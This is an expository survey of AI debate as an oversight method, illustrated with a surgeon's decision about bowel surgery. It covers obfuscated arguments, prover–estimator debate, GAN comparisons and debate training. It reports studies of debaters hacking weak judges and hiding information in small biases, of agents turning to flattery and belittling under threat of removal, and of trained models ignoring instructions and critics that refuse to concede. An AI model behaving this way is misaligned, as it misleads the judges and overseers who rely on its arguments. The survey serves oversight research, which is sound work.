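Allowing richer arguments solves part of this problem. If the debater for waiting can say "all four findings are reassuring" in one turn, its opponent has to name one that isn't or leave the statement unchallenged. Kovařík and Carey expect debates with such high-level claims to be faster and to reward consistency. The same method reduces a thousand numbers to one, and it depends on the opponent being able to identify which part of the claim is false.

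### Arguments too tangled to refute

Sometimes an opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it came up naturally in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a huge number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on it. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. Its opponent knows that some range does, but can only guess which to challenge. If it guesses wrong, the debate continues in a range where the dishonest debater's claim is true.

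One response is to forbid such shortcuts. Under the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation even if its opponent uses vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge.

Prover–estimator debate keeps the shortcuts but changes who has to find the mistake. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that this claim is true. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes and says whether the probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until a person can check what remains. The prover gains by the size of the estimator's error if it named the direction correctly,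 and loses if it didn't. The stakes rise each round so that the final comparison with human judgment counts most.

Suppose the dishonest prover has offered ten ranges, one of which contains a factor, and neither side knows which. The estimator assigns each "no factor here" claim a probability of 90 percent, but assigns almost no probability to all ten being true together. The prover might pick a range and say that 90 percent is too low. It would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover's only other reward is for giving an opening answer to which the estimator assigns a high probability, and "the number is prime" earns almost nothing.

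An honest prover can rely on winning only if it can judge correctly every subclaim that might come up, people judge the smallest subclaims correctly, and the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. For example, suppose a drug is judged to work if most studies of it are favourable, and two thirds of them are. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, a mistake in any one of those 50 would overturn the majority, so ρ would be 50.

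If the only honest argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it, so the rules reject some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. The estimator also needs access to the prover's abilities, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so each step can have only a few. The original theorem used a faulty definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

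In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an online summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. Her original problem was how to tell honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and a rule that rejects every suspicious argument doesn't do that. Her objection seems right, and how much it matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

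In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since found simpler rules for the same kinds of problem. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate outright, or picks a subclaim to challenge. With the drug studies, a debater making a false majority claim must misdescribe at least a quarter of the supposedly favourable studies, so challenging one at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. At least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 94 percent of the time. If each study must be broken down again in the same way, the chance per attempt falls to 1 in 16. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. The earlier guarantee held only on average, so the new one is more useful to anyone deciding about one patient.

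Neither theorem shows how language models will behave, but the hospital can use two ideas from them. A debater should be free to say "I can't find the mistake, but I'd put this at 60 percent", instead of having to refute a claim or accept it. It should also be able to object that a case depends on a long chain of steps and would fail if any one of them were wrong.

### Paying each side for its own cause

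*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans can uncover more of the truth than a single neutral investigator who looks at both sides. The explanation applies when investigators' pay can depend on the final decision but not on how hard they looked.

A simplified version of their argument shows how this works. Suppose that a search for evidence in favour of operating costs one unit of effort and succeeds 40 percent of the time, and that the same is true of a search for evidence in favour of waiting. If only one search succeeds, the surgeon follows that evidence. If both succeed or both fail, she keeps to a default plan, such as another scan in six hours. A neutral investigator receives a bonus whenever evidence changes the plan. (A bonus for the default plan would reward doing nothing.)

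An investigator that makes one search earns the bonus 40 percent of the time. Making both searches raises this to 48 percent (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because a second discovery cancels the first. The bonus must be 12.5 units for the extra eight percentage points to justify another unit of effort, so the investigator's pay averages 6 units for two units of effort. If two advocates instead search one side each, and each gets a bonus only if the surgeon chooses its side, each earns it 24 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A bonus of about 4.2 units is then enough, and total pay averages 2 units. If searches succeeded more than half the time, a second search would make the neutral investigator's bonus less likely, so no bonus of this kind could motivate that search.

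A neutral investigator that has found evidence for one side also has a reason to hide any evidence it finds for the other, while an opposing advocate has a reason to present it. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the same line of research, also considers pay that depends on the information agents supply, and concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

Language models don't weigh effort against a bonus in this way unless trained to. The nearest equivalent is an agent that stops reading the file once it has an acceptable answer, and giving a second agent the opposite case could plausibly prevent this. The economic argument also depends on advocates being able to conceal evidence but not forge it. Language models can misquote a file or invent an entry, so the hospital needs a way to catch these errors before it can rely on this argument.

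### When winning takes over

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents have strong instructions to win. In the basic design, four agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, discussed the same task as peers, without a judge. In each round they read everyone's earlier proposals and wrote new ones. In the competitive version, the researchers told the agents that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". In another version, a neutral judge also scored the proposals and gave advice after every round.

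The tasks were research proposals, short persuasive essays and difficult search questions with known answers. For the proposals and essays, a language model checked the factual claims against search results and gave a score from 0 to 1. Another measure, over-competition, averaged ratings of flattery, inflammatory tone, boasting and belittling of others.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary discussion | Winner takes all | Winner takes all, with neutral judge |
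|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Factual score | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factual score | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Competition did the most damage where no answer was clearly right. On the research proposals, the rating for boasting rose from 0.74 to 2.62 and the rating for belittling others rose from 0.06 to 1.59. The essay discussions drifted off topic in 80.7 percent of cases, up from 14.7 percent, although the research proposal discussions drifted slightly less often than before. The neutral judge calmed the agents and restored some of the lost factual accuracy, but on the search questions, accuracy halved when the judge was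 present. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge's comments discouraged the speculative guesses needed for hard searches.

The agents in this experiment were not advocates, which may explain why the result looks like the opposite of what the economists predict. They had no opposing answers to defend, and boasting was one of the few ways to stand out. Advocates compete by producing evidence that the other side would rather leave out. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using threats and open-ended contests, but weaker evidence against a debate between two agents with opposite cases and a file to quote from.

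Chen and colleagues' competing pair scored about 20 points below their truth-seeking pair, even though it had opposite sides and a judge. On current evidence, the most sensible instruction is to assign each debater a side to find evidence for and argue, and to tell it to concede any point that the file contradicts. This keeps the division of labour in *Advocates* but drops the order to win no matter what.

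A reward for winning also doesn't restrict how a debater wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a formal debate in which one side must report a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any report. A debater can use small biases in the reports, which don't change the outcome, to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a hospital, for example, a debater could win with true findings chosen partly to favour a particular manufacturer's implant. Holland and colleagues propose checking for biases that persist over several rounds, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it, and makes more work for the judge.

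### Assigned or freely chosen sides

If debaters choose their own answers, their choices are informative, because each agent defends the answer it found. But they may choose the same answer, which leaves nothing to debate. Assigning sides guarantees that the surgeon hears the case for both options, but one agent may then be arguing for an option it would have rejected.

In *SocraSynth*, Chang (2024) assigned opposite sides to two GPT-4 agents to push them beyond their default opinions. The system starts with a "contentiousness" of 0.9 and divides it by 1.2 after each round, so the agents begin as opponents and end with conciliatory remarks. This may produce a balanced summary for a manager, but it would mislead the surgeon, because the agents would move closer together regardless of what was in the file.

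Organisations tried staged disagreement among people long before language models existed. In devil's advocacy, one person attacks a plan, much like a critic. In dialectical inquiry, a second group develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions, which is closer to two debaters. Experiments in the 1980s, including one by Schweiger and colleagues in 1986, found that both methods led to better strategic decisions than seeking consensus. To explain this, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, reported that groups using either method produced significantly better recommendations than their members had averaged alone, while consensus groups did not. This is a modest achievement, since it does not show that the groups beat their best members. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry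 effects...*, report that earlier studies also favoured both methods over expert advice given without any conflict.

Sincere disagreement seems to work better than staged disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on how much compensation to award in a legal case. Participants read arguments that seemed to come from others in their group, but the experimenters had written them in advance. In some groups, one person argued for a higher award, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases, and the experimenters counted and classified participants' written thoughts.

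An earlier comparison of sincere dissent with devil's advocacy had found that the devil's advocate mainly led people to bolster the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, wondered whether this was because listeners didn't know what the advocate really thought, so they compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter was better than all three at stimulating solutions.

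Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a writer who has published a book on dissent offers one explanation, that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

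These results may not carry over to AI agents, which don't have convictions in the way that colleagues do. But in the compensation experiment, the same words had different effects depending on what the listeners believed about the speaker. A surgeon who knows that the hospital told an agent to argue for waiting might likewise discount a good argument from it.

The independent answers the hospital collects before a debate can partly solve this problem. If two of them conflict, the agents that gave them should debate, each defending its own. If none conflict and the hospital holds a debate anyway, it should assign one agent the opposing case and tell the surgeon that it did so. An assigned opponent is better than none, though not as good as an agent that reached the opposing answer independently.

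### Turns, rounds, sources and models

**Turn order.** Alternating turns let every statement except the last receive a direct reply. In Kovařík and Carey's game, going last never hurts the second speaker and often helps, and a debater who knows that no reply is coming can make bolder claims. They add that real debates may favour the first speaker instead, because first impressions last. Simultaneous turns treat the sides equally, but each debater can then answer only what its opponent said in the previous round. If the hospital prefers alternating turns, it can run the debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large difference between the two results as a sign that the debate is not tracking the truth. The hospital should not proceed with surgery on the basis of a verdict that depends on which side spoke last.

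**Number of rounds.** A debate needs enough rounds for the honest side to present the facts that matter and answer distractions. More rounds take more of the surgeon's time and give a debater more chances to stall, and in at least one experiment rebuttals added nothing. Kovařík and Carey show that when pieces of evidence are independent, each side does best to use its strongest ones, in any order. If both sides also present their strongest evidence first, the judge can stop once the trailing side could not catch up even if all its remaining points were as strong as its latest. Three rounds seem a reasonable limit for the hospital, and the debate can stop earlier if a debater concedes. If the surgeon's opinion swings after every statement, there is more reason to order another test than another round.

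Both debaters should see the entire file, because a debater who hasn't seen the nursing notes can't object when the other side leaves them out. The judge may see much less. In the original proposal, debaters can reveal small parts of a source that is too large for her to read, but the revealed parts must be impossible to fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed on heads if nobody shows the coin. The surgeon therefore needs to be able to open any entry that a debater cites, even if she opens only one or two.

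**Checked quotations.** A simple program can compare each quotation with the file and flag any that don't match, as the system built by Chen and colleagues does. This takes almost no compute and catches invented evidence before the judge reads it. But an accurate quotation can still mislead if, for example, "Lactate 4.1" comes from a result that a later test replaced. The opponent has to find the later test, because the program only checks that the quoted entries exist.

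**Same or different models.** In theory, debaters should have the same abilities. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving wrote that a stronger or very different agent might steer towards arguments that its opponent couldn't answer, so the opponent needs to know whatever the first agent knows. Two copies of one model come close to meeting this requirement, but they tend to share blind spots. The results of Chen and colleagues favour different models, as long as neither is much weaker. Two models of similar strength from different developers are a fair compromise. The hospital should also swap their sides in trial debates to see whether one wins whichever side it defends.

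### The hospital debate written out

Suppose two agents have read the patient's file separately, and one recommends surgery tonight while the other recommends waiting a day. They defend those answers over three rounds. Both write at the same time, and each statement is limited to 100 words. Each claim about the patient must quote the file, and a program checks the quotations. Neither agent may introduce new evidence in the third round, because the other could not respond to it. Each agent is instructed to make the strongest honest case for its answer and may concede points.

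In the first round, the debater for surgery writes: "The scan report includes the line 'reduced blood flow to one loop cannot be excluded', and the 20:10 blood test shows 'lactate 4.1', which is high. Part of the bowel may be losing its blood supply. If so, delaying surgery by a day could mean he loses the bowel or dies."

The debater for waiting writes: "The admission note says 'has kept nothing down for two days', so he is dehydrated, and dehydration raises lactate. The drug chart says 'blood thinner taken 08:00', so he will bleed more tonight than tomorrow. Most blockages like this clear without surgery. Give fluids, watch him and scan again in the morning." The program confirms both quotations and marks the sentence about most blockages as a general claim with no source in the file.

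After reading these, the debater for surgery looks for evidence about dehydration and finds the nursing notes. "If dehydration were the cause, fluids should have lowered the lactate. The nursing notes record '00:15, lactate 4.2 after four hours of fluids', so it has not fallen. The bleeding risk is real, but the team can prepare for it tonight. If the team waits until tomorrow and the bowel dies, nobody can revive it."

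The debater for waiting writes its second statement without seeing that reply: "The scan report says only that loss of blood supply to the loop 'cannot be excluded'. The examination note says 'abdomen soft, no guarding', which is reassuring. The case for surgery rests on one blood result that has an ordinary explanation."

In the last round, the debater for waiting must address the second result: "I withdraw my claim that dehydration explains the lactate. The soft abdomen and the blood thinner still count in favour of waiting, but less than I thought. I now put the chance that waiting is the better choice at 35 percent." The debater for surgery replies to the remaining objection: "A soft abdomen doesn't rule out an early loss of blood supply. The scan alone would not justify operating, but the lactate has stayed high despite treatment. I put the chance that surgery tonight is better at 75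 percent."

The surgeon opens the nursing notes, checks that the 00:15 sample belongs to this patient and that the fluids ran for four hours, and examines his abdomen again. She decides to operate tonight and records her confidence as 80 percent. She writes that she chose to operate because the lactate did not fall with fluids.

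## Training debaters by competition and the comparison with GANs

Both debaters in the hospital example worked from written instructions. Running a language model doesn't change it, so the same models will argue the same way in their next debate. To train them, a developer runs thousands of debates, rewards each debater according to the verdict, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that statements like the winning ones become more likely. Many researchers skip this step and only prompt models to oppose each other. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, for example, the debaters were not trained on the verdicts.

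Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-known systems that learn by competition. The two networks in a GAN improve by exposing each other's faults, as debaters do in training.

### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks together. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into a sample, such as a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator, D, receives a picture x and outputs D(x), the probability that x is real and not generated. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. One formula covers both:

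min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real pictures in the first term and over generated pictures in the second. The total is high when the discriminator gives real pictures a probability near 1 and generated pictures a probability near 0. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise the total and updating the generator to lower it.

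Suppose that 3 percent of the real pictures show a seven with a crossbar, but only 1 percent of the generated ones do. In a mixture of equal numbers of real and generated pictures, three out of four crossed sevens are real, so the best possible discriminator gives them a probability of 0.75. In general, its output is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the frequencies of x among real and generated pictures. Since crossed sevens usually pass as real, the generator can lower the total by producing more of them. Once they make up 3 percent of its output as well, the best possible answer is 3 / (3 + 3), or one half. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best discriminator's total is lowest, at −log 4 or about −1.39, only when the two frequencies match for every picture. The discriminator then outputs one half everywhere, because nothing is left that distinguishes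 generated pictures from real ones.

The proof that training reaches this point assumes that the networks have unlimited flexibility and that the discriminator reaches its best response before each change to the generator. Real networks meet neither condition. If the generator trains too far ahead of the discriminator, it may keep producing the same few pictures, so the developer has to keep their training in balance.

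### Matching the parts to a debate

| | GAN | Two debaters with opposite answers | Proposer and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learns | Generator and discriminator | Both debaters, often copies of one model | Both roles, often one model |
| What finds faults | Discriminator | Each debater | Critic |
| What sets the reward | Discriminator | Judge, usually fixed | Judge, usually fixed |
| Check against the truth | Real examples | Usually none | Usually none |
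| Sign of success | Discriminator outputs one half | Judge picks the right answer | Proposer's answers improve |

In both debate training and GANs, a learner faces an opponent that improves along with it, whereas a fixed list of test questions would not get harder. If the debater for surgery learned to win by citing one high blood result, the debater for waiting could learn to look for a later result that contradicts it. The debater for surgery would then do better by checking for later results before citing the high one.

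The comparison with GANs is weakest for the judge. GAN training can correct the discriminator at every step because the source of each picture, real or generated, is recorded. If the generator finds a flaw in the discriminator, later updates can remove it. Nobody can correct the judge of a hard question this way. The hospital will learn what happened to the 70-year-old after surgery, but never what would have happened if the surgeon had waited. The judge also usually doesn't learn during debate training, so the debaters can keep exploiting any error it makes at the start until training ends.

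Two debaters with opposite answers also have symmetric roles, while a generator and a discriminator have different tasks, so an output of 50 percent means different things in the two settings. A 50 percent output from a properly trained discriminator indicates that the generated pictures are as good as real ones, whereas a judge that ends every debate at 50 percent has learned nothing from the arguments.

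A generator also gets more detailed feedback than a debater. Its training signal passes back through the discriminator and indicates how each small change to a picture would affect the discriminator's output. A debater typically gets one score for a whole statement, which doesn't identify the sentence that persuaded the judge.

### Verifiers that learn from known answers

Prover–verifier games are closer to GANs because the verifier, which acts as the judge, is also trained. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes training models to write solutions that a small verifier could check, using school mathematics problems. It reports a tension between solving problems well and writing solutions that are easy to follow. Elasky and colleagues point out that these games are meant to produce readable reasoning, whereas debate is meant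 to reach a true conclusion.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to ease this tension by separating solving from explaining. One model solves the problem. A "faithful" translator then writes a convincing proof of the solver's answer, while a "sneaky" translator, which is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, writes a convincing proof of a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell proofs of correct answers from proofs of incorrect ones. The sneaky translator resembles the counterfeiters, the verifier resembles the police, and problems with known answers take the place of genuine banknotes. A theorem in the paper shows that when the verifier commits to its strategy first, at equilibrium the faithful translator represents the solver's answer accurately, and the verifier accepts proofs of correct answers and rejects the others.

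This design needs a large set of questions with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that later work would need few such answers or none, which would make the method relevant to decisions like the surgeon's.

### A debate as the reward for treating sepsis

A hospital might also use debate to train a system that recommends treatments. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, trained such a system on the records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. One debater argued for their system's choice and the other for a baseline system's. The debaters were small networks, not language models, and could only take turns revealing one of the patient's 44 measurements, up to six in total. A judge network then decided which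 treatment those measurements justified better.

The verdict became part of the reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × clinical reward + λ × debate reward

The clinical reward was +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not, with smaller amounts along the way for changes in organ function. The debate reward was +5 for a win, 0 for a tie and −5 for a loss. The weight λ sets how much the debate reward counts. With λ at 0.25, survival would still count for much more than winning the debate. A final treatment decision for a patient who survived would earn 12.5 if it won its debate (0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 5) and 10 if it lost.

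Adding the debate reward produced treatment choices that the judge strongly preferred to the baseline system's, with little loss in estimated patient outcomes. The debaters also made the judge better at identifying the better-justified treatment. It was right 65 percent of the time when it saw six random measurements, about 70 percent when SHAP, a standard method for explaining a model's output, selected the six, and nearly 90 percent when trained debaters selected all six in favour of that treatment.

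A harder test added an opponent trained to make the judge choose the other treatment, and each side revealed three measurements. Accuracy fell to 38 percent when the supporting agent had trained alone, but stayed at about 85 percent when it had trained by debating. The comparison slightly favours the debaters because they could respond to the opponent's choices, while the agent trained alone had to reveal its three measurements first. Still, a gap of about 47 points is good evidence that practice against an opponent teaches an agent to choose evidence that is hard to undermine.

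The experiment got around missing labels by assuming that the clinician's treatment was always better justified than a randomly chosen alternative. Debaters trained this way can learn to support what clinicians already do, but not to recognize where clinicians are wrong. The debaters also had no way to misstate a measurement, and all the estimates of patient outcomes came from old records.

### Self-play on short stories

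In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself. The copies debated questions about short stories that they could read and the judge could not. One defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one, and each gave two speeches quoting the story. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts to improve its calibration, and they did not update it while training the debaters.

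The debaters first learned from transcripts of earlier debates. During self-play, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, and the program played out the rest of the debate from each. The speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's answer became the preferred example. Training made the model more likely to write speeches like the preferred one, in proportion to the difference in the judge's confidence. The reward depended only on that confidence, so the debaters received no extra credit for defending the correct answer.

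On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned from transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, which argued for one answer with no opponent. Training made the consultants more persuasive too, but it did not make the judge more accurate. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less than before. Debaters that were more persuasive to the judge they trained with also tended to be more persuasive to GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98, against 0.51 for consultants). This suggests that the debaters learned more than how to persuade one particular judge, although two judges from the same developer may share weaknesses.

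It is less clear how much of this came from direct argument. Averaged over different stages of training, the judge was right 68 percent of the time after hearing one consultant. Combining its separate judgments of two consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72 percent. When the judge read both consultants' speeches together, it was right 75 percent of the time, even though neither consultant had seen the other's case. A real debate raised this to 77 percent. The judge was just as accurate when each debater gave one speech, with no chance to reply, as when each gave two. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing evidence for both answers, and little came from refutation, the main reason Irving and colleagues expected debate to work. Stronger models might make better use of their replies than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

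### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In the two main training experiments of 2026, the proposer chose its own answer, so the rules never forced it to defend a false one. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Training rewarded the proposer when the judge accepted its solution and the critic when the judge rejected it. For comparison, they trained one proposer without a critic and another whose reward depended directly on whether its answers matched the correct ones.

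The proposer became more accurate on new problems in every run. With the weak judge, debate's final accuracy was between those of the version without a critic and the version trained on correct answers, as Wells and colleagues had expected. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the methods ended with similar accuracy.

Debaters trained to win can also learn to exploit the judge. In the four-turn debates with the weak judge, the verdicts agreed with the correct answers far less after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer still kept improving. One likely reason is that the training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that did better than average. Even if the judge accepts only one attempt in eight, the proposer can learn from the verdicts, as long as the judge is more likely to accept correct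 solutions than wrong ones. A surgeon has only one debate and needs its verdict to be right, so the same judge would be far less useful to her.

Wells and colleagues present the results as an illustration. The results come from one run of each method, and more work had gone into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. The models also had to keep each piece of reasoning short.

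Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) trains one model using another model's verdicts as the reward. Reward hacking means getting a higher reward without doing the task better. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

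Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic slowed the rise in accuracy but kept it near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when the reward was based on correct answers. Debate thus closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training with correct answers.

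The two-point gain is small, and it comes from comparing three runs without a critic to four with one. The stability matters more, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Debate still did better than training without a critic. Letting the proposer reply to the critique helped further, though it had made no difference with the normal judge. Replies may therefore be most useful when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

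The training also overrode the models' instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. If training rewarded only winning, the hospital's debaters would probably stop conceding points, even though the rules allow it. To prevent this, training would have to reward concessions, for example by giving credit for withdrawing a claim that the file contradicts.

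### Whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues reported that debate with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. But Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which an untrained critic may outperform a trained one. If that is right, debate benefits from having an opponent but not from training the two against each other, and the comparison with GANs is much weaker.

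*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses ten programming questions to test a substitute for training that takes less compute. The researchers generated up to 20 answers to each question and kept the one the judge rated highest. Without a critic, choosing from more answers raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed both effects, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. Selecting the best critiques as well brought small gains that could be due to chance.

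Ten questions are too few to settle the matter. Selection can also find only behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, while training can produce behaviour that was almost absent at first. But Kenton and colleagues' test was preliminary, and they give few details. The evidence for using a critic is currently stronger than the evidence for training one.

A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge can limit what a critic learns. The critic learned to label solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct labels, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

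### Winning and being right

Competition trains debaters to win the judge's verdict. When the verdict is right often enough, the proposer's answers get better, but the arguments don't necessarily become more honest. In a blog post about the Google DeepMind experiment, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that the critic may lie if this leads to better answers from the proposer.

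This is reasonable for a developer who will discard the critic, but a surgeon would read its critiques and might act on them. The same training could therefore make a model a better adviser on its own but a worse debater. In early runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic won on almost every problem, so the developers set limits of 50 to 150 words. They acknowledge that such limits may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

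*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives another, theoretical reason for caution. It studies debaters that don't know the judge's standards and must learn them from one verdict at a time. It proves that in some cases opposed debaters can never learn to give correct answers, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. When the debaters cooperate, the second still raises objections, but in good faith, to help the judge reach the right conclusion.

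Lechner and colleagues also show that a judge's errors can multiply a learner's mistakes. If the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then in some cases k wrong verdicts cause every learner to make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. For instance, if d is 5, 100 wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 500 mistakes. A learner that is shown the answers directly, with 100 of them wrong, can keep its mistakes much closer to 100 over a long run. These are worst cases built for the proofs, and nobody has shown how often real debates resemble them. But they suggest that a judge with a low error rate can still train a learner poorly.

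Cooperative training also has problems. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes training for peer discussion. In one example, agents running on a trained Qwen3-4B model discussed a mathematics problem over several rounds, and more of them switched to a wrong answer that came with longer reasoning.

A hospital would do best to start with prompted debaters. If it wants to train its own, computing power may not be the main expense. Wells and colleagues estimated about $250 for 100 training steps, or roughly 51,000 short debates. No surgeon could judge that many, so a model would have to judge the debates during training, and a person would judge them afterwards. The experiments on short stories and mathematics tested trained debaters only with models as judges, so the hospital would need to check that the benefit carries over when its surgeons judge.

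The hospital would also need to keep some past cases with known answers out of training. Surgeons who operated on a blocked bowel saw whether it had lost its blood supply, so the hospital could use those patients' files to test whether trained debaters lead a judge to the right answer about blood supply. It should record the judge's accuracy separately from how often each debater wins, and stop training if accuracy falls. Patients who recovered without surgery are harder to include because nobody looked directly at the bowel.

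## Computing a verdict with an argumentation framework

An argumentation framework represents the debate as a graph and calculates a verdict from it, whereas the designs described so far rely on a person, a model or a vote count to settle the dispute. The same graph always gives the same verdict. The graph is the weak point, because language models usually write the arguments, decide which ones attack which others, and assign their weights. In most tests, the calculated verdicts have been less accurate than a model's direct answer unless the developers trained the scoring or started from a strong model's opinion.

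### Which arguments stand

Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) studies how people argue and how a computer might do the same. Its framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The calculation does not depend on how the arguments are worded.

A set of arguments *defends* an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. The arguments that stand are those in the *grounded extension*, the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. The computation starts with the empty set, adds every argument that the current set defends, and repeats this step until nothing changes. No member of the resulting set attacks another.

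The earlier example from the hospital has three arguments:

- A: "The lactate is high, so operate."
- B: "Dehydration explains the lactate." This attacks A.
- C: "Four hours of fluids did not lower it." This attacks B.

The first pass starts from the empty set, which defends only arguments that have no attackers, so it adds C. C attacks B, A's only attacker, so the second pass adds A. The third pass changes nothing, so A and C are accepted. B is rejected because C attacks it and nothing attacks C.

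Some arguments end up undecided, meaning neither in nor out. If the graph contained only "operate tonight" and "wait a day", each attacking the other, the empty set would defend neither, so the grounded extension would be empty and both arguments would be undecided.

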